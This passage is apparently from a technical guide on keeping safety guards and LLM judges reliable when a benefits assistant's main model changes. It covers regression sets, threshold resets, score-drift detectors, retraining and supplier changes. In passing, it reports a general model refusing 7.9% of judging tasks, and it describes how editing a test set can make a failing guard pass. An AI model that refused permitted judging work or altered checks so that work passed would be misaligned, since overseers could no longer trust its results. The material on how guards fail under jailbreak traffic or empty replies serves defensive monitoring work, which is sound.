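In step 4, testing each guard separately shows which one is at fault. The rewriter's test uses every violation that people found, including those the classifier missed. Testing the whole chain catches faults that appear only in combination, as happened with the two replacements in BARBICAN.

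If 1% of claimants get the new version in step 7, it answers about 100 questions a day, few enough for people to read every answer. They would see less than one violation a day, too few to measure recall, but they would quickly notice a large fault, such as a formatting change that makes the guards replace a fifth of answers with the standard message.

Both models are live during this step, so the software has to send each answer to the guards tuned for the model that produced it. If the team switches back to the old model, it also has to restore the old guards and thresholds. Otherwise, guards tuned for the new model would be checking the old model's answers.

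### Stored questions and stored answers

A *regression set* is a fixed collection of labelled examples that a team runs again after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends using 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run every time, and storing them under version control with the prompts they test.

When the main model changes, the team has to test the guard on fresh answers from the new model, so it needs to store the questions and the guidance retrieved for each. Old answers with their labels are useful for testing changes to the guard, but an unchanged guard gets the same result on them however badly it handles the new model's answers.

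The old labels don't carry over to these answers. The old model may have answered "Should I drop my housing claim?" with a recommendation, and the new one with a neutral explanation.

Labelling 10,000 new answers at two minutes each would take more than 300 hours. Instead, people can label every answer that either version of the system flagged, plus a random sample of those that both passed. The sample gives only a rough estimate of how many violations both versions missed. In an invented example, if a sample of 500 from 9,675 passed answers contains one violation, the best estimate for all 9,675 is 19, but the true number could plausibly be from 1 to about 100.

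*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for evaluating whole LLM systems instead of single models, recommends testing each update on a persistent regression set and a fresh one. The persistent set lets the team compare versions. The fresh set covers what claimants are asking now, for example about rates that changed in April, and shows whether the team has gradually tuned its guards to the persistent set.

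Anyone who can edit a regression set can make a failing guard pass by deleting an example or changing a label. This needn't be malicious. On the evening before a release, it is easy to decide that three failing examples were probably mislabelled. Some precautions are cheap:

- A second person approves every change to the set.
- The people who tune the guards never see part of it.
- Each test result includes a *hash* of the set, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character.

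If the set includes examples from user complaints, someone should confirm each complaint first, because an outsider could otherwise add false examples. The team should also replace claimants' personal details with invented ones in the same format, so that the personal-data rule can still detect them.

### What average accuracy hides

A new model can score higher than the old one and still fail on many questions that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these losses for five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six sets of multiple-choice, maths and programming questions. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but the share of right answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. Four of the results were:

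| Update | Questions | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | Harder maths (MATH) | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

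In the second row, Qwen3 lost 365 right answers out of 3,000 questions and must have gained about 428, since it finished 2.1 points ahead. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that guesses at a multiple-choice question may guess differently next time.

Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that could predict which answers would get worse. One candidate was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much less likely the new model found the old model's answer:

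drift = (−log P_new(old answer) + log P_old(old answer)) / number of tokens

They tested whether each signal improved on predictions from the new model's confidence alone. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for school maths. For harder maths and programming, comparing the versions helped more often, but the best signal varied from one update to the next. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

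The predictions also got much worse without labels. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the questions the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59 to 0.63 on all the questions. A live service could expect results closer to the second range, because it doesn't know which of the old answers were right.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three test cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, and it was small. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old Gemma model recovered 5 of the 17 lost answers but got others wrong, for a net gain of about three. They had also chosen the signals after seeing the results.

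The tests used models that answer questions, not guards, and a guard that only chooses between two labels might be more predictable. Still, the results give the benefits team no reason to rely on a shortcut. Most of the signals also require token probabilities or hidden states that a vendor may not provide. Comparing the guards' decisions one by one is safer.

### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues define a simple measure for this comparison. Let g_old(x) be what the old version of the system does with request x, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person, and let g_new(x) be what the new version does. The outcome-change rate is

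D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

which a team estimates as the share of stored requests whose outcome differs between the versions. For the benefits assistant, the outcomes are sending the answer unchanged, sending a rewritten answer and sending the standard message. A test on 10,000 stored questions might give this table (invented figures):

| Old version | New version: unchanged | New version: rewritten | New version: standard message |
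|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9,675 | 150 | 30 |
| Rewritten | 64 | 50 | 13 |
| Standard message | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The outcome changed for 269 requests, so D is 2.7%. The new version flagged 180 answers to questions whose old answers had passed, and passed 71 answers to questions whose old answers the guards had flagged. The other 18 requests moved between a rewrite and the standard message. The number of flagged answers rose by only 109, from 145 to 254, because the 71 newly passed answers offset some of the 180 newly flagged ones.

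A change isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the 71 may be questions on which the new model stopped giving advice. The measure is useful because it gives people a list of 269 requests to read, which is a day or two of work.

D also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, as Abbas and colleagues point out. The new model could state the wrong savings limit in any of the 9,675 answers that both versions sent unchanged, and the rewriter could drop a condition from any of the 50 that both versions rewrote. Their paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They recommend scoring correctness separately.

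A low overall rate can hide a large change for a small group. If 200 of the questions come from carers and the outcome changes for 60 of those questions, the rate for carers is 30%, but the 60 changes add only 0.6 percentage points to D. The team should calculate D separately for each benefit and type of claimant.

Some of the differences may also be random, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, the team can run the old version twice. If its two runs differ on 90 requests, about a third of the 269 changes may not be caused by the upgrade.

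### Resetting the threshold

If a guard still scores the new model's violations higher than its acceptable answers, the guard may only need a new threshold. The team sets it the same way as the first, but using acceptable answers from the new model. For a false-positive target of 1%, the team puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the guard's scores for those answers.

The accuracy of the result depends on the number of answers, n. The standard error of the false-positive rate is about

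√(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

which is 0.3 percentage points for 1,000 answers and 0.1 for 10,000. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the target. With 1,000 answers, the benefits assistant could therefore end up flagging anywhere from about 40 to 160 good answers a day. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 80 to 120. The larger sample is worth having, since most of the extra answers need no label and cost only computing time.

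The team also has to measure recall again, on labelled violations from the new model. If that model breaks the policy 30 times in 10,000 answers, the team would need about 67,000 answers to ordinary questions to collect 200 violations. It can find them faster by asking questions that have drawn advice in the past, though recall on those may differ from recall on ordinary traffic.

A new threshold isn't always enough to repair a guard. In the earlier invented example, acceptable answers scored higher after the upgrade and violations scored lower. Restoring the 1% rate left recall at only 73%, so a guard in that state needs a different repair.

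### Choosing a repair

The repairs below run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Repair | Symptom that calls for it |
|---|---|
| Fix the parser | Empty or unreadable guard replies, many identical scores, or a pattern that suddenly stops matching |
| Reset the threshold | AUROC is steady, but the false-positive rate or recall has moved |
| Recalibrate the scores | AUROC is steady, but a router or combined score that uses the guard's number makes bad decisions |
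| Edit the policy prompt | An LLM judge repeatedly misreads one rule or one kind of wording |
| Retrain the guard | AUROC has fallen, and no threshold gives acceptable results |
| Redesign the chain | Each guard works alone but the chain fails, or retraining doesn't help |

Parser faults are worth ruling out first because they can look like more serious ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a fault in LLM judges that reason before they answer. With a 16-token limit, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores for 100 prompts. Their hidden reasoning had used up the limit, and the software assigned the empty replies a default score.

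A higher limit solves this, but the right limit depends on the text. With o3, half the scores on harmless prompts were valid at a limit of about 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with added attack text needed about 117. The harmful prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the reason. A team that tested only on harmless text could still choose a limit that fails on the texts the guard is meant to catch. The software should count an empty reply as a failed check, never as a "safe" verdict.

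Recalibration adjusts the scores so that they match how often the guard is right. A simple version takes g, the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", and computes

new score = σ(a × g + c)

where the team fits a and c on labelled answers from the new model. If a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. A guard with a single threshold therefore gains nothing that a new threshold wouldn't give it. Recalibration matters when other parts of the chain use the score itself. For example, a router might send answers that score between 0.6 and 0.8 to the rewriter and higher ones to a person.

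Editing a judge's prompt takes minutes but can break something else. Commey tested changes to the prompts of two small models on three kinds of task, with 30 cases for each. Stricter formatting instructions improved data extraction for both models. But when Commey added general rules to the user's prompt for Qwen 2.5, the number of answers that passed a check on citations and content fell from 26 to 9. The sample was small, and the prompts were for writing answers rather than judging them. Edits to a judge's prompt could have similar side effects, though, so the team should run the whole regression set after every edit, not just the examples that prompted it.

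If the operator can read the guard's hidden states, a correction layer like the one Sandoval and Topcu built is worth trying before retraining. For activation probes, Duan's realignment can restore a probe's ranking without new labels, but Shire and Kim's results show that the threshold still has to be checked afterwards.

Retraining a guard or changing its prompt also changes its scores, so the team has to reset the threshold again afterward. The old model's stored answers also become useful again, because the team can use them to test whether the repaired guard still works on that model's text. This matters if one set of guards has to serve both models during the release.

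### Watching the scores after release

The team won't have labels for most live answers, but it can watch the guard's scores. Leong tested a detector that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the detector computes

D_KS = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent scores are below 0.3, D_KS is at least 0.25. The detector raises an alarm when D_KS exceeds a limit set using streams of unchanged traffic.

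Leong ran the detector on four guards, giving each a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. This was an easy test, because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. It also didn't measure whether the guards had become less accurate.

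False alarms would be a problem for a busy service. Depending on the guard, between 2% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams set off an alarm, and each stream had only 500 prompts. The benefits assistant gives 20 times that many answers a day. At the same rates, and if each run of 500 answers were independent, it would have at least one false alarm on 33% to 86% of days.

Varied traffic makes this worse. When Leong combined harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code, one guard's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The benefits team should therefore set the limit using its own traffic and collect a new reference sample after each upgrade. With the old sample, the detector would keep flagging a change to the main model that the team already knows about.

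The detector would also miss a rise in rare violations. Suppose they double from 50 to 100 a day and nothing else changes. Only 0.5% of the day's scores are affected, so the true difference between the two distributions can be at most 0.005. But two samples of 10,000 scores from identical traffic typically differ by about 0.012 by chance.

Counting flagged answers works better here. At 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the daily total would rise from about 145 to 189, and it normally varies by only about 12 either way. Neither method detects violations that the guard scores as safe, so people still have to read a random sample of the answers it passes.

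Leong also tried to make the guards adjust themselves after an alarm. Instead of a single label, the adjusted guard returns a set that may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The set is meant to contain the right label 90% of the time, a share known as *coverage*. If the set is empty or contains both labels, the guard abstains, and a person could decide.

The change in traffic lowered coverage sharply in most tests. Llama Guard 3's coverage fell from 89% to about 54% on public jailbreaks. Leong tried to restore coverage by giving more weight to the old examples that most resembled the new traffic. A small classifier estimated the resemblance from the guard's hidden states. But for three of the four guards, it separated old from new texts so completely that every old example got the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had almost no effect, and Llama Guard 3's coverage rose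 only to about 56%.

Compressing the hidden states to 32 numbers before the comparison raised Llama Guard 3's coverage to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. The method failed again for ShieldGemma at 64 numbers and for both guards at 128. Leong tested the compressed version on only one kind of change and didn't measure how often the guards abstained by returning both labels. A guard that always abstained would have perfect coverage but leave every decision to a person. For now, the better response to an alarm is to have people label a sample of recent answers and then choose a repair.

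### A production guard that retrains itself

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that checks questions and answers. The Chinese company Sangfor put it into service on 30 March 2026 and had produced six retrained versions by June. Sangfor retrained it because of new threats, but the maintenance process would be similar for a new main model.

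A round begins when staff confirm that the guard handles a kind of harmful text badly and collect at least 30 examples of it. A program built on several LLMs then writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. A second program checks their labels and runs the current guard on each one eight times. It keeps every example that the guard got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 80% or less, plus a smaller number of easy ones.

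A third program trains a new guard from the original base model, using the examples kept from all rounds so far. Because each version starts afresh, Sangfor can discard a bad one and return to the version before it. The program then decides what to do from the guard's F1:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90% on the new threat | Write new training examples |
| At least 95% on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
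| Anything else | Train further on the remaining errors |

If a round fails twice, a person takes over. This happened with one of the 15 threats Sangfor faced between April and June, an attack in a language with little training data.

A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to write the training data, 3 to check it, and 6 to train on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The further training adds about 8 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat.

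In tests on two threats, leaving out the easy examples lowered F1 by about 9 points on each. If the benefits team retrains its classifier after an upgrade, it should therefore include new answers that the classifier already labels correctly as well as those it gets wrong.

Each of the six versions scored above 95% on the threat it was built for, but some other results got worse. F1 on OpenAI's moderation test set fell from 77.8% to 73.8% in the fourth version, then recovered to 77.0% in the fifth. On an outside collection of prompts rewritten in classical Chinese, a threat from the first round, F1 fell from 97.3% to 94.6% and then to 93.1% over two rounds. Further training in the fifth round improved results on every threat the guard had already been trained on, but lowered F1 from 73.2% to 68.7% on one it had not yet been trained on.

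The release rule lets such losses accumulate because it compares each version only with the previous one. A guard could lose 4 points on the same threat in each of five rounds, 20 points in total, and pass every time. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent this.

F1 is also a poor basis for a release decision. On role-play prompts, Sangfor's first version had an F1 of 84%, although it flagged 67% of the harmless ones. The benefits team would do better to set separate limits for recall and the false-positive rate. For the most serious violations, it could follow Abbas and colleagues, who require a system to meet fixed limits on severe harms before anyone compares its average performance.

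To use this process after a main-model upgrade, the team would have to start the round itself, using examples of new answers that the guard had misjudged. It would also need a different source of training data, because Sangfor's examples come from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, and a guard trained on their writing could still misread the new main model's style. The new model's own answers would be better training data, but people would have to label them, so the round would probably take more than two hours of staff time.

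## What upkeep costs, and when to use fewer models

Sangfor retrains one guard. An operator with four has to repeat much of that work for each of them. For every guard, the benefits team would have to maintain the following:

| Item | When it needs work |
|---|---|
| Labels | The main model or a rule changes |
| Threshold | The main model, the guard or the traffic changes |
| Prompt or list of categories | A rule changes, or a judge keeps misreading one |
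| Hosting | A supplier changes its price or software, or closes the service |
| Test set | A rule changes, or someone confirms a complaint |
| Owner | The person responsible leaves |

A budget can easily leave out the person responsible for a guard. If nobody is responsible for the tone guard, an alarm about its scores goes to people who have other work and may not know whether they are allowed to switch the guard off.

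### A budget for one year

Suppose the benefits assistant has four rules that need a trained guard. They cover descriptions that identify someone, personal advice, tone, and statements that the guidance doesn't support. The team can train four small classifiers or one larger classifier that returns four labels. The main model changes three times a year, and each change damages the guarding of one rule badly enough to require retraining. At £40 an hour for staff, a year might cost (invented figures):

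| | Four separate guards | One combined guard |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling new answers | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Testing and resetting thresholds | £2,400 | £1,200 |
| Retraining | £3,600 | £5,400 |
| Owners' routine work | £3,840 | £1,920 |
| Hosting | £6,000 | £2,500 |
| Total | £24,840 | £20,020 |

Retraining the combined guard takes 45 hours each time, compared with 30 for a separate guard. It takes longer because new examples for one rule can change the guard's verdicts on the others, so the team has to retest all four labels.

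The combined guard is £4,820 cheaper, mostly because of hosting. But the difference depends far more on the assumption in the first row that the four separate guards share one set of labelled answers. At each update, people read 1,500 answers and spend three minutes checking each against all four rules. If each guard's owner instead collected 1,500 answers and spent two minutes checking each against one rule, labelling would cost £24,000 a year and the total for separate guards would rise to £39,840, about twice the cost of the combined one. A team with separate guards could therefore save more by sharing labels than by then merging the guards.

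Separate guards are cheaper when rules change often. Each extra round of retraining costs £600 more for the combined guard, so its cost advantage disappears after about eight extra rule changes a year.

An LLM judge would need no retraining, but at an invented price of 0.2p a call, checking 3.65 million answers a year would cost £7,300. With the same labelling, testing and routine work as the combined guard, the total would be £19,420, plus the time spent editing prompts. The three designs cost about the same if they share labels, so how many violations each one misses should usually matter more than its price.

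### When a supplier changes the guard

The budget covers only changes to the main model, but a guard run by another company can change too. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that scores text for categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. OpenAI states in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies based on category scores may need recalibration over time. After an upgrade, an answer that the benefits team used to block could start reaching claimants, even though the team had changed nothing.

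The scores may change less in future. Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that they would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That still allows some change, and the published test results can't be used to tell how much, because they date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover later datasets or models (OpenAI, *Omni moderation information for developers*). The team can check by scoring the same 200 stored answers every week. Because the text stays the same, any lasting change in the scores must come from the service.

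Suppliers can also shut down a guard. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct migration support and mentions only that various tools inspired by Perspective exist.

An operator that uses Perspective to check tone should run its regression set through both Perspective and the replacement before that date. Afterwards, it can't tell which of the old guard's decisions the new one reverses unless it has stored the old scores. It also can't simply copy the old threshold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike most real traffic. They also report that Perspective read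 only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A replacement that reads whole answers may flag more of them for that reason alone.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing it or letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a public set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. An operator whose flags halved after such an update might have thought the main model had improved.

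Running an open guard on the operator's own hardware avoids these surprises, because the guard's weights stay the same until the operator replaces them. But the operator has to pay for the hardware and maintain the software.

Using several suppliers means more dates to track. In an invented example, the main model changes three times a year and each rented guard changes twice, so a team with four guards from four suppliers has 11 changes to test, compared with 5 for a team with one guard. Rented LLM judges also have retirement dates. In *Deprecation notice*, an email to developers, OpenAI said it would withdraw a set of older models over the next three to six months. Its list of retirements shows about six months between notice and shutdown for some of its image models.

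### Four places to put the policy

Apart from separate guards, a combined guard and an LLM judge, there is a fourth option, which is to train the main model itself to follow the policy. The designs compare as follows:

| | Separate guards | One multi-label guard | One LLM judge with the whole policy | Training the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | That of the slowest guard, if they run in parallel | One pass | Usually the longest, especially with written reasoning | No added wait |
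| Explanation | Which guard fired, and its score | Which labels fired, and their scores | A rule number and written reasons, which may not be the real ones | Only what the answer itself states |
| Changing a rule | Retrain one guard | Retrain the guard and retest every label | Edit the prompt and test it | Train the main model again |
| Main-model update | Each guard may need a new threshold or retraining | One guard to repair, but any label may be affected | The judge reads unfamiliar answers, and may change too if it is the same model | The behaviour itself may change |
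| Failure | Usually affects one rule | Can affect every rule | Can affect every rule | Nothing outside the model catches it |

Separate guards are the easiest to test, because a fault in one leaves the others' scores unchanged. DeLuca and colleagues designed IBM's OneShield with separate detectors, and IBM updates each one periodically with production data. An operator can also buy the best guard for each rule from a different supplier. This is attractive because guards with similar average scores in *Poly-Guard* did well on different rules.

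Using several guards means maintaining more interfaces. A router that takes results from four guards has to handle four output formats, and any of them can change. If one guard learns to correct another, the team also risks a correction cascade. A single multi-label guard such as GLiGuard removes most of these interfaces and dependencies, but a bad update or a faulty setting can then weaken every rule at once.

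The same trade-off applies to outages. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) records 90 minutes of elevated errors in the hosted moderation model. If its traffic is even, the benefits assistant gives about 625 answers in 90 minutes. If every check failed during that time, sending the answers anyway would let about three bad ones reach claimants, while withholding them would leave about 625 people with the standard message. If the guards came from separate suppliers, the others would keep working and only one rule would go unchecked.

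But an outage is more likely with four suppliers than with one. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single service. An operator that withholds answers whenever any guard is unavailable would therefore be better off with one supplier. Either way, the software has to recognise a failed check, because OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores.

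### Fixed categories and written policies on the same prompts

Researchers at the bank Capital One ran guards of both kinds on the same prompts and hardware in *AdaGuard*. In one test, each prompt came with a list of written policies based on 20 categories that the researchers had kept out of their own guard's training. The table compares those results with XSTest, where the idea of harm is conventional:

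| Guard | Reads the policy | F1, written policies | F1, XSTest | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | No | 73.7% | 88.8% | 0.8 s |
| WildGuard, 7B | No | 77.5% | 93.2% | 1.4 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Yes | 86.7% | 89.4% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | Yes | 77.7% | 83.0% | 63.0 s |
| Gemma 4, 26B (general model) | Yes | 88.8% | 94.5% | 3.9 s |
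| AdaGuard, no reasoning | Yes | 86.6% | 87.3% | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard policies only | Yes | 88.2% | 90.0% | 7.5 s |

With written policies, gpt-oss-safeguard at low reasoning effort beat WildGuard by 9 points but took more than five times as long. On XSTest, WildGuard scored 4 points higher. A trained classifier can therefore be faster and more accurate when its built-in categories match the operator's rules.

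The gap on written policies would probably be wider for a rule like the ban on personal advice. The researchers built their policies from public safety datasets, so Llama Guard and WildGuard could already detect many of the harms.

Extra reasoning didn't always help. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took about a minute per prompt and scored 9 points lower than at low effort. The researchers don't explain the drop, but some replies may have reached the output limit before giving a verdict, as happened in Leong's tests of other reasoning models.

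AdaGuard can turn reasoning on or off for each policy. This took 7.5 seconds, compared with 11.6 when it reasoned about every policy, and the F1 on written policies was the same. But Gemma 4, a general model not trained as a guard for these tests, scored higher than AdaGuard in half the time. The benefits team would want to try a general model before taking on the upkeep of a specialised judge. The tests covered users' messages rather than a main model's answers, and the researchers were ranking their own guard, so the team would have to repeat the comparison on its own answers.

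Much of a judge's delay comes from writing out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons in its hidden states and takes 57 milliseconds. GuardReasoner, a guard of the same size that writes out its reasoning, takes 792 milliseconds and has a slightly lower F1 on users' requests (81.0% against 82.8%).

A faster guard also costs less to run. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation in some of its launches. That reasoning lets OpenAI change its policies without the delay of retraining a classifier, which helps because it often releases a new model with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

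### One long prompt or one rule at a time

In *SafePyramid*, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it checked one rule at a time, and the results by type of policy suggest why. The score is the share of conversations in which the list of broken rules is right or nearly right:

| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
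|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 56.8% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 64.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 12.1% | 64.7% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| About 33 rules, in made-up terminology | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.9% | 32.1% |

Most of the smaller judge's drop in score came from exceptions, which are rules that cancel or tighten others. Adding them cut its score from 56.8% to 12.1% when it read the whole policy, but barely lowered it when the judge checked one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 handled the whole policy much better. When the rules were independent, it did slightly worse checking them one at a time than reading them together.

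The improvement came partly from splitting the prompt and partly from the researchers having already organised the relevant policy text for each rule in the one-rule tests. An operator would have to organise its own policy text and repeat the work after every policy change. Checking 29 rules separately also takes 29 calls. The benefits assistant has only four rules, so it could reasonably begin with a single prompt, as GOV.UK Chat did.

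A general model can also decline to act as a judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the whole-policy cases, and the researchers left these out of its score. An operator has to decide what happens to an answer that the model declines to judge. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the operator's policy is only one of several layers of instructions. A model should follow moderation rules only where they agree with the layers above them, the paper argues, so a policy that looks like a set of hard rules may not work that way.

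### Training the behaviour into the main model

A main model that has learned not to give personal advice can write a good answer the first time. The claimant doesn't have to wait for a check or a rewrite, and no rewriter can drop the savings limit from the answer. There is also no threshold to reset and no connection between models that could fail.

An operator that rents its main model usually can't train this behaviour itself. It can put the policy in the model's instructions, but the GOV.UK Chat team didn't find that sufficient. An operator that hosts an open model can train it, but has to repeat the training whenever it changes models.

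Further training can also change behaviour that the model already had. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b to apply written policies, then tested both as ordinary chatbots on difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers fell from 95.0% to 86.4% in conversations about suicidal or self-harming intent and from 83.2% to 76.7% for threatening harassment, but rose from 88.8% to 92.5% for personal data. OpenAI calls the losses minor and doesn't recommend using the new model as a chatbot, so this wasn't a normal upgrade. The mixed results are still a good reason to test each behaviour separately at every release.

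The usual objection to relying on training alone is that there is no backup if it fails. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes this argument about robots, where a mistake can cause physical harm before anyone reacts. DeLuca and colleagues add that a model's built-in safety can share the model's blind spots, though they were presenting their own separate system. Safety training and external guardrails are compatible, and OpenAI uses both.

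### When each design makes sense

Separate guards are reasonable when the rules need different methods, when they change often, or when different teams are responsible for them. They also suit an operator that can't risk losing every check at once. Each guard needs an owner, and the guards should share labelled answers wherever possible.

One multi-label guard suits a small team with stable rules, a tight limit on delay and enough labelled violations of every rule. The team also has to be willing to retest every label whenever it retrains the guard to improve one.

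If a rule is new and the team has few examples, an LLM judge is the better starting point. It works best with a short policy that has few exceptions, and with either low traffic or a cheaper guard in front of it. The team should first confirm that changing the policy changes the judge's verdicts.

Training the main model makes sense for an operator that controls the model and wants it to produce fewer violations. Relying on training alone is reasonable only where an occasional bad answer does little harm. An operator that rents its model can still benefit from the vendor's training but has to measure that benefit again at each release.

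The benefits assistant's rules differ enough that a mixture of methods is sensible. A pattern can check for card numbers, and one multi-label classifier with a low threshold can screen all 10,000 answers. An LLM judge can then apply the current advice rule to the answers the classifier flags.
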